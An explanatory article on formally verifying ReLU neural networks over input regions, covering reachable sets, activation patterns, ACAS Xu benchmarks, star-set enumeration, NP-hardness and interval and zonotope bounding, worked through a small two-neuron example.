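# Verifying ReLU neural networks over a region by bounding their reachable outputs

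## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network over a region?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because the inputs form a continuum and a finite number of tests always leaves some unchecked. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, compare this with ordinary software, where tests can reveal faults but cannot guarantee that there are none. Engineers once ran an aircraft collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged even that insufficient to rule out faults in a neural version, since a bad input could lie between two simulated ones.

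Networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) are suited to proof because they are made of affine pieces. Within each piece, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For a limited region of inputs, a computer can therefore calculate a set that contains every possible output without running the network on every input. If that set contains no unsafe output, the network is safe over the whole region.

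### Layers, weights and pre-activations

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies an activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. The ReLU is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is on when z is above 0 and off otherwise. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. Training sets the weights and biases, and a verifier reads them directly and treats them as fixed.

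Many other common components can also be written as linear maps and ReLUs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are all linear, as is batch normalisation after training. Max pooling reduces to ReLUs through the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

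A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons with zero biases, and one output y:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

### Why the network is affine on each piece

The ReLU is the only step in such a network that is not affine, and its slope changes only at zero. The network is therefore affine over any set of inputs that share the same on/off state for every neuron.

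To see this in general, write the first layer's pre-activations as W1 x + b1, with the weights in the matrix W1 and the biases in the vector b1. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For every input that produces those states, ReLU(W1 x + b1) equals D1 (W1 x + b1): multiplying by 1 keeps a positive number, and multiplying by 0 does exactly what the ReLU does to a negative one. The first layer's output is then an affine function of x. The second layer applies its own affine map to that output, and an affine map of an affine map is again affine, so the second layer's pre-activations are affine in the original input too. Fix their states in a matrix D2 and carry on. For two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) the result is

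f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3,

which multiplies out to A x + c, with a single matrix A and a single vector c for all inputs that share those states. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes the same construction with one binary mask per layer.

The complete list of on/off states is the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear piece. Each neuron contributes one condition to the piece, which is that its pre-activation is positive if the neuron is on and not positive if it is off. With the earlier layers' states fixed, that condition is a linear inequality in x, and the piece is the set of inputs that satisfy all the inequalities. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this holds at any depth, with one inequality per hidden neuron, so every piece is a convex polyhedron, with flat sides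 and no dents. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) describe the boundaries where neurons switch in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. With one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, or along a hyperplane when there are more than two inputs. In a deeper network, a later neuron's boundary can bend, but only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

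In the example, let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]. The neuron z1 switches along the line x2 = −x1 and z2 along the line x2 = x1. These lines are the diagonals of the square, and they cut it into four triangles.

| z1 | z2 | Part of the square | Output on it | Values reached, edges included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right-hand triangle | y = 2x1 | 0 to 2 |
| on | off | top triangle | y = x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
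| off | on | bottom triangle | y = x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| off | off | left-hand triangle | y = 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring formulas agree along their shared edge. On the line x2 = x1, for instance, 2x1 and x1 + x2 are equal, so we can assign a point on the line to either side.

Papers use the term "linear region" inconsistently. Hanin and Rolnick complain that authors conflate the set of inputs with one activation pattern and the set on which the network computes one affine function. These sets can differ, as in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has different activation patterns for positive and negative x but returns x for both. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several competing definitions, some of which allow non-convex regions. Here, a linear piece always belongs to one activation pattern and is always convex.

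### Input region, property and reachable set

A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a property. The input region is the set of inputs over which the proof must hold, usually a box that gives each input variable its own lower and upper limit. The property defines which outputs count as safe. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the problem as one implication: if x lies in the input region X, then f(x) lies in the safe set Y. In the running example, X is the square and the property is "y is at most 2.5".

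The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces as x runs over X. In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) state that the network is safe exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set have no point in common. They also show that if the input region is a union of polyhedra, so is the reachable set of a ReLU network, because each affine piece maps a polyhedron to a polyhedron. In the example, the reachable set is the union of the ranges in the last column of the table, which is the interval [0, 2]. Every unsafe output lies above 2.5, so the property is true.

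Four pieces are easy to list, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most verifiers therefore begin with an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more.

### Proved, violated, unknown

Suppose a verifier has calculated, by whatever method, that all outputs of the example network lie in [0, 2.4]. Nothing in this enclosure exceeds 2.5, so the property is proved for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, even though the verifier has not found the true maximum output.

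A coarser calculation might give the enclosure [0, 3], which includes unsafe values between 2.5 and 3. No input produces these values, but the verifier cannot determine this from the interval alone. The same enclosure also overlaps the unsafe set for the property "y is at most 1.5", which is false because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. An overlap with the unsafe set therefore does not establish whether a property is true or false.

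An overlap therefore generally proves nothing, and the verifier must return "unknown". To return "violated", it needs a counterexample, which is an input from the region for which the network's actual output is unsafe. An overlap is conclusive only if the enclosure lies entirely inside the unsafe set, in which case every input in the region violates the property. This exception is of little practical use, because any input from the region would then serve as a counterexample.

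A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or "violated". Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some questions open. Extending the limit lets it answer more of them, but extra time doesn't help a verifier that stops at one fixed over-approximation.

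Published tools differ in how they use the three answers. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, a solver based on over-approximation may report "violated" whenever its enclosure extends outside the safe set, even if the property holds; they count such a solver as sound but incomplete. Le and colleagues call the same outcome "unknown". In the annual competition for verification tools, when tools disagree, the judges accept a claim of violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the property (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One entrant that year, SobolBox, samples inputs and refines the most extreme outputs it finds. Its developer describes its "property holds" answer as high-confidence but unsound, so that answer is a test result rather than a proof.

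### What a smaller region buys

Over the full square, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, so both neurons of the example can switch between on and off. In the smaller box with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], z1 ranges from 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and so does z2. Both neurons are therefore on for every input in this box, which leaves only one activation pattern, and the network is exactly y = 2x1 there. The verifier can compute the output interval, [1, 2], without splitting into cases or approximating.

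A neuron is stable if its pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole input region, and unstable if the sign can change. A verifier can replace a stable neuron with the identity if it is always on, or with zero if it is always off. Only unstable neurons add cases to consider, and U of them produce at most 2 to the power U activation patterns, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes for the general piecewise-linear case. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) notes that a model with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need case distinctions, will likely be much easier to verify than a model with 200 ReLUs that all need them.

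Whether a neuron is stable depends on both the neuron and the region, and even a small region can leave it unstable. If we move the small box, without changing its size, to x1 and x2 both in [0.25, 0.75], z1 stays positive, but z2 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is unstable. Both neurons are unstable in every box around (0, 0), where all four triangles meet, however small the box is. A method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2016 assumed a neighbourhood so small that every ReLU was fixed. Katz and colleagues objected that it is unclear what such a method should do with a point on a switching boundary.

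*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding exactly whether a ReLU is stable over an input region is NP-hard, so verifiers use computed bounds on z instead. If the lower bound is at least 0 or the upper bound is at most 0, the neuron is stable. Otherwise, it may still be stable, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much time a verifier saves by computing bounds locally, using a handwritten-digit classifier trained for robustness. Their verifier normally bounds the neurons over the small box around each image. In a comparison run, it computed the bounds as if the input could be any valid image, and imposed the small box only afterwards. The mean time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, and the mean number of nodes in the solver's search tree rose from 1.91 to 649.63. The slower time excludes 3,593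 seconds that the verifier spent once on bounds it could reuse for every image. These timings are old, but the slowdown has the same cause as in the toy example, where wide inputs leave more neurons undecided.

Verifying the network over a smaller region proves a narrower claim. The shrunken box covers one sixteenth of the original square, and the formula y = 2x1 is wrong on most of the rest.

### Robustness as a positive margin

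The most common property to verify in research on image classifiers is local robustness. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest-scoring one. Small changes to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make it pick a wrong label. Verification checks whether any change within a given limit can do this.

Take an image x0 with correct label c and let every pixel vary by at most ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the box also stops at those limits: with ε = 0.1, a pixel of value 0.95 may range from 0.85 to 1. For each rival label j, define the margin

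m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

the lead of the correct label over the rival. The classifier is robust on the box exactly when the smallest value of m_j(x) over the box is above 0 for every rival j. With ten possible digits there are nine margins to check.

A margin is a difference of two outputs, so a verifier can append it to the last layer as one more affine step and treat the result as the network's output. Robustness then has the same form as the toy network's property, a limit on a single number. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.3 on a margin, no change within the box can raise that rival's score to the correct label's. A lower bound of −0.3 is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. Some papers reverse the sign. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) maximises the rival's lead over the correct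 label, so a negative maximum proves robustness.

A complete verifier can determine exactly what fraction of a test set is robust. For one digit classifier and ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a proof of robustness for all the others. Each proof covers only the images in the box. Shifting a digit, or rotating it by a few degrees, usually changes many pixels by more than 0.1, so the new image falls outside the box.

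### The ACAS Xu aircraft networks

The second standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It reads the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder, then issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3. The original design stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers trained neural networks that could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

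Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of this replacement. It consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, unlike the image classifier, which picks the class with the highest.

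Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. The first has the same form as "y is at most 2.5": if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The third covers a head-on approach, where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite), and both aircraft are fast. In that box, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. At least one of the other four advisories must score lower at each input, but it can be a different one at different inputs.

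All three answers turned up in their results. The verifier proved the third property on all 42 networks to which it applied. It ran out of time on the seventh, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers a very wide input region. On the eighth it found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. (Papers in this field often print "UNSAT" for a proved property and "SAT" for a violated one, because the solver searches for an input that breaks the property.)

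A genuine counterexample can reveal a fault in the property rather than in the network. The second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 of the 36 networks violated it. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, since the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Each of the ten properties concerns the scores for a single reading of the sensors, and none covers collisions. Proving what happens when an aircraft follows the advice for a minute also requires a model of its flight.

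The prototype has become a standard benchmark for verifiers. In the 2025 competition, the organisers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original runs had taken days.

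## Why not check every input or every linear piece?

The most direct check runs the network on a grid of inputs that covers the region. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so 100 values for each input give 100^5 = 10^10 grid points. A computer that evaluates a million inputs per second would finish in just under three hours. A network that classifies 28 × 28 pixel digit images has 784 inputs. Even two values per pixel give 2^784, or about 10^236, grid points, which is too many for any computer to evaluate.

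A grid also proves nothing about the inputs between its points, because a few ReLUs can hide a spike there. Consider the function

1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.501) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.502) + ReLU(x − 0.503)].

A ReLU network with one input can output 0 everywhere except between 0.501 and 0.503, where its output rises to 1 at 0.502. A grid check at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on would see only 0s. If outputs above 0.5 are unsafe, the network passes this check even though its output at 0.502 is unsafe.

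Some networks do have finitely many inputs. A policy is a network that chooses an action from the current state of a game or a machine. If the states are discrete, like positions on a board, a program can start at the initial state, run the network, apply the chosen action, and repeat until it finds no new states. Explicit-state model checkers work this way, and the result is a proof about every state the policy can reach. But each new variable multiplies the number of states. Ten variables with 100 values each allow up to 10^20 states, and using one bit to mark each state as visited would take about 12 million terabytes. If the state includes continuous quantities such as distance or speed, the checker has to round them, and its proof then covers only the rounded system.

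### Closing the gaps with a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that if no input variable changes by more than r, the output changes by at most L × r. Evaluating the network at a grid point therefore also bounds the network's output throughout a small box around that point.

In the running example, the steepest pieces are y = 2x1, y = x1 + x2 and y = x1 − x2. On each of them, the output changes by at most 2r when each input changes by at most r, so L = 2. A grid on the square with points 0.5 apart, edges included, has 25 points, and the largest output on them is 2. Every input in the square is within 0.25 of a grid point in both coordinates, so these 25 evaluations prove that y is at most 2 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 everywhere in the square.

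Getting a good L is difficult because the smallest valid L is the steepest slope on any linear piece, and finding it exactly can require going through the pieces. A faster method computes one factor per layer: add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and take the largest total in the layer. The product of these factors is a valid L, since a ReLU never makes a change larger. In the example, both layers have a factor of 2, which gives L = 4. This is twice the true value because the calculation allows z1 and z2 to rise at their maximum rates simultaneously, while z1 = x1 + x2 rises fastest when x2 increases and z2 = x1 − x2 rises fastest when x2 decreases. With L = 4, the points must be 0.25 apart, so the grid grows from 25 points to 81.

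The excess can compound with depth. If each of six layers made L too large by a factor of 2, the total factor would be 64, and a five-input grid would need 64^5, or about a billion, times as many points. With 784 inputs a grid is impractical, so the bound has to be applied from the image alone. If the correct label leads a rival by 3 and the margin has L = 20, the correct label stays ahead of that rival for any change of less than 3/20 = 0.15 per pixel. If the quick calculation gives L = 2,000 instead, the proof covers only changes of less than 0.0015 per pixel.

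### Pushing polytopes through the layers

Instead of checking points on a grid, a verifier can use the fact that the network is affine on each piece to send whole sets of inputs through it and compute the reachable set exactly.

Xiang and colleagues do this one layer at a time with polytopes, which are bounded convex sets with flat sides. The algorithm first applies the layer's weights and biases to a polytope, which gives the polytope of all possible pre-activations. For each of the 2^n on/off patterns of the layer's n neurons, it then adds one inequality per neuron to keep only the part of the polytope where the pattern holds, and sets the coordinates of the off neurons to zero. (The printed formula for mixed patterns omits setting these coordinates to zero, although the derivation before it includes it.) Many patterns leave an empty set, which the algorithm drops. It repeats the procedure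 on each remaining set at the next layer.

In the running example, the first layer maps the square to a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2) in the plane of z1 and z2. The four patterns cut it into quarters:

- With both neurons on, the quarter is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the ReLUs leave it unchanged.
- With only z1 on, the quarter collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
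- With only z2 on, it collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
- With both off, it shrinks to the point (0, 0).

The output layer adds the two coordinates. The triangle gives outputs from 0 to 2, and the other sets give no outputs outside that range, so the reachable set is [0, 2], as before.

Xiang and colleagues ran the algorithm on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven ReLUs each. With 49 neurons, the worst case is 2^49 sets, or about 5.6 × 10^14. The algorithm produced 20 sets after the first layer and 1,250 at the end, so nearly all the patterns were empty. The computation still took 1,238 seconds on one core and 705 seconds on four. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 grid points, and every output fell inside the computed set.

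### Star sets

Part of this cost comes from how the computer stores a polytope. A list of inequalities makes it easy to cut the set, but applying a layer's weights to it can require a conversion to a list of corners and back, which is slow in high dimensions. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the conversion by storing the set as a star. A star consists of a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and a list of linear constraints on m coefficients. It represents every point of the form

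c + α1 v1 + … + αm vm, where the coefficients satisfy C α ≤ d.

The algorithm applies a layer with weights W and biases b by replacing c with W c + b and each vi with W vi, without changing the constraints. It cuts the star where some pre-activation changes sign by adding one constraint on the coefficients, without changing the centre or vectors. Both steps are exact. An ACAS Xu star keeps just five coefficients throughout, even though each layer's output has 50 coordinates.

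For each neuron in turn, the algorithm solves two linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) to find the smallest and largest values of the neuron's pre-activation over the star. If the neuron is stable on that star, the algorithm doesn't split the star. If the neuron is unstable, the algorithm splits the star into an "on" star and an "off" star, and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the "off" star. With k unstable neurons, the algorithm ends with at most 2^k stars, the same limit as for activation patterns.

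For the example network, the coefficients are α1 = x1 and α2 = x2, so z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 − α2. Cutting at z1 = 0 and then at z2 = 0 produces four stars, one for each triangle of the square. Each star keeps its constraints in terms of the original inputs, so it also identifies the unsafe inputs. For the false property "y is at most 1.5", the star of the right-hand triangle has output 2α1, so its unsafe inputs are those with x1 above 0.75. The top triangle adds the inputs with x1 + x2 above 1.5, and the bottom triangle adds those with x1 − x2 above 1.5. Together these are all the counterexamples, whereas most verifiers stop after finding one. Tran and colleagues also found all the counterexamples to a made-up property of an ACAS Xu network. Of its 421 stars, 60 reached the unsafe set, and collecting the corresponding inputs took about a second.

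They report that exact stars verified ACAS Xu properties about 19 times faster than Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, but the star algorithm used 90 cores and Reluplex did not use parallel computing. In the one single-core comparison they report, stars took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. The advantage over the older polytope method is clearer, because both ran on the same 90 cores and stars were on average more than 70 times faster. A later paper on the group's tool, *NNV*, reports tests of all 45 networks on the third property with four cores. Exact stars took 1,371 seconds in total and Reluplex took 28,454.

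### How many pieces are there?

A faster way to store each set doesn't reduce the number of sets, which depends on how many linear pieces meet the input region. For one hidden layer, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) reduces the count to a known problem in geometry: into how many regions can n hyperplanes divide a space? With n0 input dimensions, the largest possible number is

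1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, n0),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n hyperplanes. Two lines can divide a plane into four regions, which is the case in the running example. Three lines can divide it into seven, although three neurons have eight on/off patterns. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 2,369,936 regions, against 2^50, or about 10^15, patterns.

The formula also bounds the number of linear pieces in a deep network. Within any piece of the earlier layers, the next layer's pre-activations are affine in the original inputs, so its 50 neurons can cut that piece into at most 2,369,936 parts. A network with the ACAS Xu shape has six such layers, and therefore at most 2,369,936^6 pieces, or about 2 × 10^38. This is far fewer than 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90), but still far too many to enumerate.

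Some networks of this shape come fairly close to the limit. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that with L hidden layers of n neurons, the largest possible number of pieces grows at least as fast as

(n / n0)^((L − 1) n0) × n^n0.

For n = 50, n0 = 5 and L = 6, this is about 3 × 10^33, up to a constant factor. The result shows that weights giving this many pieces exist, but training may never find them. Hanin and Rolnick therefore studied the average number of pieces when the weights are random. According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), they derived an upper bound on this average under mild assumptions. For a trained network and a particular region, the best evidence is a count of the pieces, which the exact algorithms produce as they run.

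| Network and input region | ReLUs | Sets found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 3 inputs, box from −1 to 1 | 49 | 1,250 | Xiang and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu network 2-8, third property | 300 | 421 | Tran and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu network 3-3, ninth property | 300 | 338,600 | Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* |
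| ACAS Xu network 1-9, seventh property | 300 | hundreds of millions before the first counterexample | Bak and colleagues |

The three ACAS Xu networks are the same size, so the differences come partly from the weights but mostly from the region. The third property covers a narrow head-on approach, while the seventh covers the entire input space.

A small region helps because it leaves fewer neurons unstable, and having few inputs helps further. Suppose 20 neurons in the first layer are unstable over a box. With five inputs, these neurons can divide the box into at most 21,700 pieces. With 784 inputs, the formula doesn't reduce the count, and the 20 neurons can produce all 2^20 = 1,048,576 patterns. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends stars to image networks, gives a worst case of 2^N sets for a single ReLU layer with N pixels. This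 growth limited the exact method that Tran and colleagues tested on digit classifiers. With 140 neurons, the method proved robustness to changes of 0.0058 per pixel but ran out of memory on larger changes. With 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour limit.

### Why no algorithm is fast on every network

A better algorithm might avoid listing the pieces, but no algorithm can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Katz and colleagues show this by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether setting each variable to true or false can make every clause true. The compact construction below uses the same idea.

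Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. If p, q and r are the values of the three terms in a clause, one ReLU computes the clause's value:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)).

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. For "a or b or not c" it simplifies to 1 − ReLU(c − a − b). When each input is either 0 or 1, this is 0 only for a = 0, b = 0, c = 1.

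Fractions would break this encoding. If every input is 1/2, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause gets the value 1 even when the formula can't be satisfied. A second gadget therefore imposes a penalty on fractions:

penalty = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

The penalty is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, with a peak of 1/2 in the middle.

Let the output y be the sum of all the clause values minus the sum of all the penalties. For a formula with m clauses, y cannot exceed m. It reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "y is less than m" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution, and any counterexample is a solution. A verifier that could quickly settle every property of this kind could quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

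The problem is also in NP, because the activation pattern of a counterexample is a short certificate of a violation. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, so a linear program can find an unsafe input on that piece in polynomial time.

The construction needs only one hidden layer, so hardness doesn't depend on depth. But it does need a separate input for every variable of the formula. If the number of inputs stays at five, the number of pieces given by the hyperplane formula for one hidden layer grows only like n^5, and a program can go through them in polynomial time. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and for two-level lattice networks, a special architecture. The time to verify them is polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else about the problem is fixed. With 784 inputs,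 the polynomial may have a degree in the hundreds, so the theorem is practical only when there are few inputs.

Worst-case hardness also means only that no fast algorithm can verify every network. A particular network may still be easy to verify if it has few unstable neurons or if its outputs stay far from the unsafe set.

### Where enumeration still competes

ACAS Xu has few inputs and a modest number of neurons, and enumeration works well on it. Bak and colleagues tested the first four properties on all 45 networks (180 problems), with a limit of ten minutes each on a laptop. Their basic star algorithm, which finished each layer before starting the next, solved about 90. Following one path to the output before going back for the others raised this to about 120, mainly because it found counterexamples sooner. They then avoided many of the linear programs by first checking each neuron's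 range on a looser set that takes less computation, which raised the total to about 145. The program solved all 180 with further improvements and 12 parallel threads. On the ninth property, it explored the same 338,600 paths as the original star tool but ran about 150 times faster.

Finding a violation can be much quicker than proving there is none, since one unsafe piece is enough. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a search that moves from one piece to its neighbours. The search identified the networks that violate the third and fourth ACAS Xu properties after checking a single piece. For most of the networks that violate the second property, 10,000 pieces were enough. A proof by this method has to cover every piece in the region.

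Exact sets are also useful for checking several properties over the same region, because the verifier can compute the reachable set once and check each property against it. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, computing the reachable set took about 95% of the verification time on average, so each extra property adds little time.

Enumeration can waste effort even on a small network. The first ACAS Xu property limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, but Bak and colleagues note that on one network the score is always below 1. A very rough enclosure would be enough to prove the property there, yet an exact method still goes through every piece in a large input region. On this property, their program was slower than Neurify, a tool that bounds the outputs with intervals and splits the region where the bounds are too loose. The method in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural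 Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which computes exact sets in a different way, was slower than Neurify's predecessor, ReluVal, on the same property and for the same reason.

Rough enclosures also have limits. Bak and colleagues ran a method that encloses all the outputs in a single star, and it proved only 68 of the 180 problems. Their exact program was also quick on those 68.

On larger networks, exact enumeration is now usually a last resort. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still describes exact stars as often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional systems. Kaulen and colleagues report that the two star-based tools in the 2025 verification competition, NNV and nnenum, came fifth and sixth of seven. In that competition, NNV usually searched for counterexamples first, then tried looser and then tighter over-approximations, and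 computed exact sets only if those failed and the problem was small enough.

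## How are the outputs bounded without listing the pieces?

A verifier can avoid listing the pieces by calculating bounds at each layer that hold for every input in the region. When a neuron could be either on or off, the verifier uses bounds that are valid in both states, so it doesn't have to split the problem in two. The result is an over-approximation of the reachable set.

Program analysts call this abstract interpretation. They run a program on sets of values instead of single values, and replace each operation with one that returns a set containing every possible result. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) used the technique to certify the local robustness of neural networks. The tightness of the final enclosure depends on what the verifier records about each neuron. It can record only the lowest and highest values, which is fastest, or also how the value depends on the input.

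### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic stores one interval per neuron. Suppose the inputs to an affine layer lie in a box with centre μ, and r lists how far each input can move from the centre. The layer's outputs, W x + b, then lie in a box with

centre W μ + b and radius |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. If input i moves by at most r_i, its contribution to a neuron with weight w_i moves by at most |w_i| r_i, and in the worst case all these movements add up. The ReLU step is simpler. Because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

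*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule in this form. An equivalent version handles positive and negative weights separately, but it needs four matrix products per layer instead of two.

In the running example, the input square has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The first layer adds x1 and x2 for one neuron and subtracts them for the other, so |W| r = (2, 2), and both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, both neurons lie in [0, 2]. The output adds them, which gives

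y in [0, 4].

The true range is [0, 2]. The intervals for z1 and z2 are exact, since each variable reaches both −2 and 2. The error arises only when the last layer adds the two neurons, because interval arithmetic discards the correlation between them. An output of 4 would require z1 = 2 and z2 = 2 at the same input, but z1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where z2 is 0.

Interval arithmetic can lose precision even when no neuron is unstable. On the small box from earlier, with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], both neurons are on and the true range of y is [1, 2]. Both pre-activations lie in [0.25, 1.25], so interval arithmetic gives y a range of [0.5, 2.5]. This range is too wide because it includes the uncertainty in x2 twice, although x2 cancels in the exact sum.

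Gowal and colleagues avoid one such loss at the output by merging the last layer with the property. Suppose a neuron's output a lies in [0, 2], the correct label's score is 3a + 1, and a rival label's score is 2a. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, it gets [1, 7] and [0, 4], so its lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4 = −3. If it subtracts the formulas first, the margin is a + 1, which is at least 1, and this proves robustness against that rival.

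### Zonotopes

A verifier can keep the correlations by writing every quantity as an affine form:

value = c + g1 e1 + g2 e2 + … + gk ek, with each e between −1 and 1.

The e's are called noise terms, and all neurons share them. If two neurons depend on the same input, the same noise term appears in both forms and can cancel when a later layer subtracts one from the other. A single form ranges from c minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients to c plus that sum. Together, a layer's forms describe a zonotope, which is a polytope that is symmetric about its centre. A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are that each noise term lies between −1 and 1.

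An affine layer scales and adds these forms without error. On the small box, x1 = 0.75 + 0.25e1 and x2 = 0.25e2. Both neurons are on, so y = z1 + z2 = 1.5 + 0.5e1, which gives the exact range [1, 2].

An unstable ReLU needs an approximation because its graph has a bend. If l and u are the bounds on its pre-activation z, we can enclose the graph in a strip between two parallel lines. Let

λ = u / (u − l) and μ = −u l / (2(u − l)).

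The lower edge of the strip is λz, which passes through the bend at the origin. The upper edge is λz + 2μ, which passes through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Every point on the graph lies between these edges, so

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ e_new

for some value of e_new between −1 and 1. Each unstable neuron gets its own new noise term, since the verifier doesn't track how the error at one neuron relates to the error at another.

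On the full square, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 1/2:

ReLU(z1) = 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5 + 0.5e3

ReLU(z2) = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.5 + 0.5e4

y = 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4

The coefficients of the noise terms add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3 because e2 cancels. A sum of two ReLUs can never be negative, but the lower bound has worsened to −1 because the strip extends below zero wherever z is negative. Intervals and zonotopes both contain every true output, so a verifier can compute both and keep the overlap, [0, 3].

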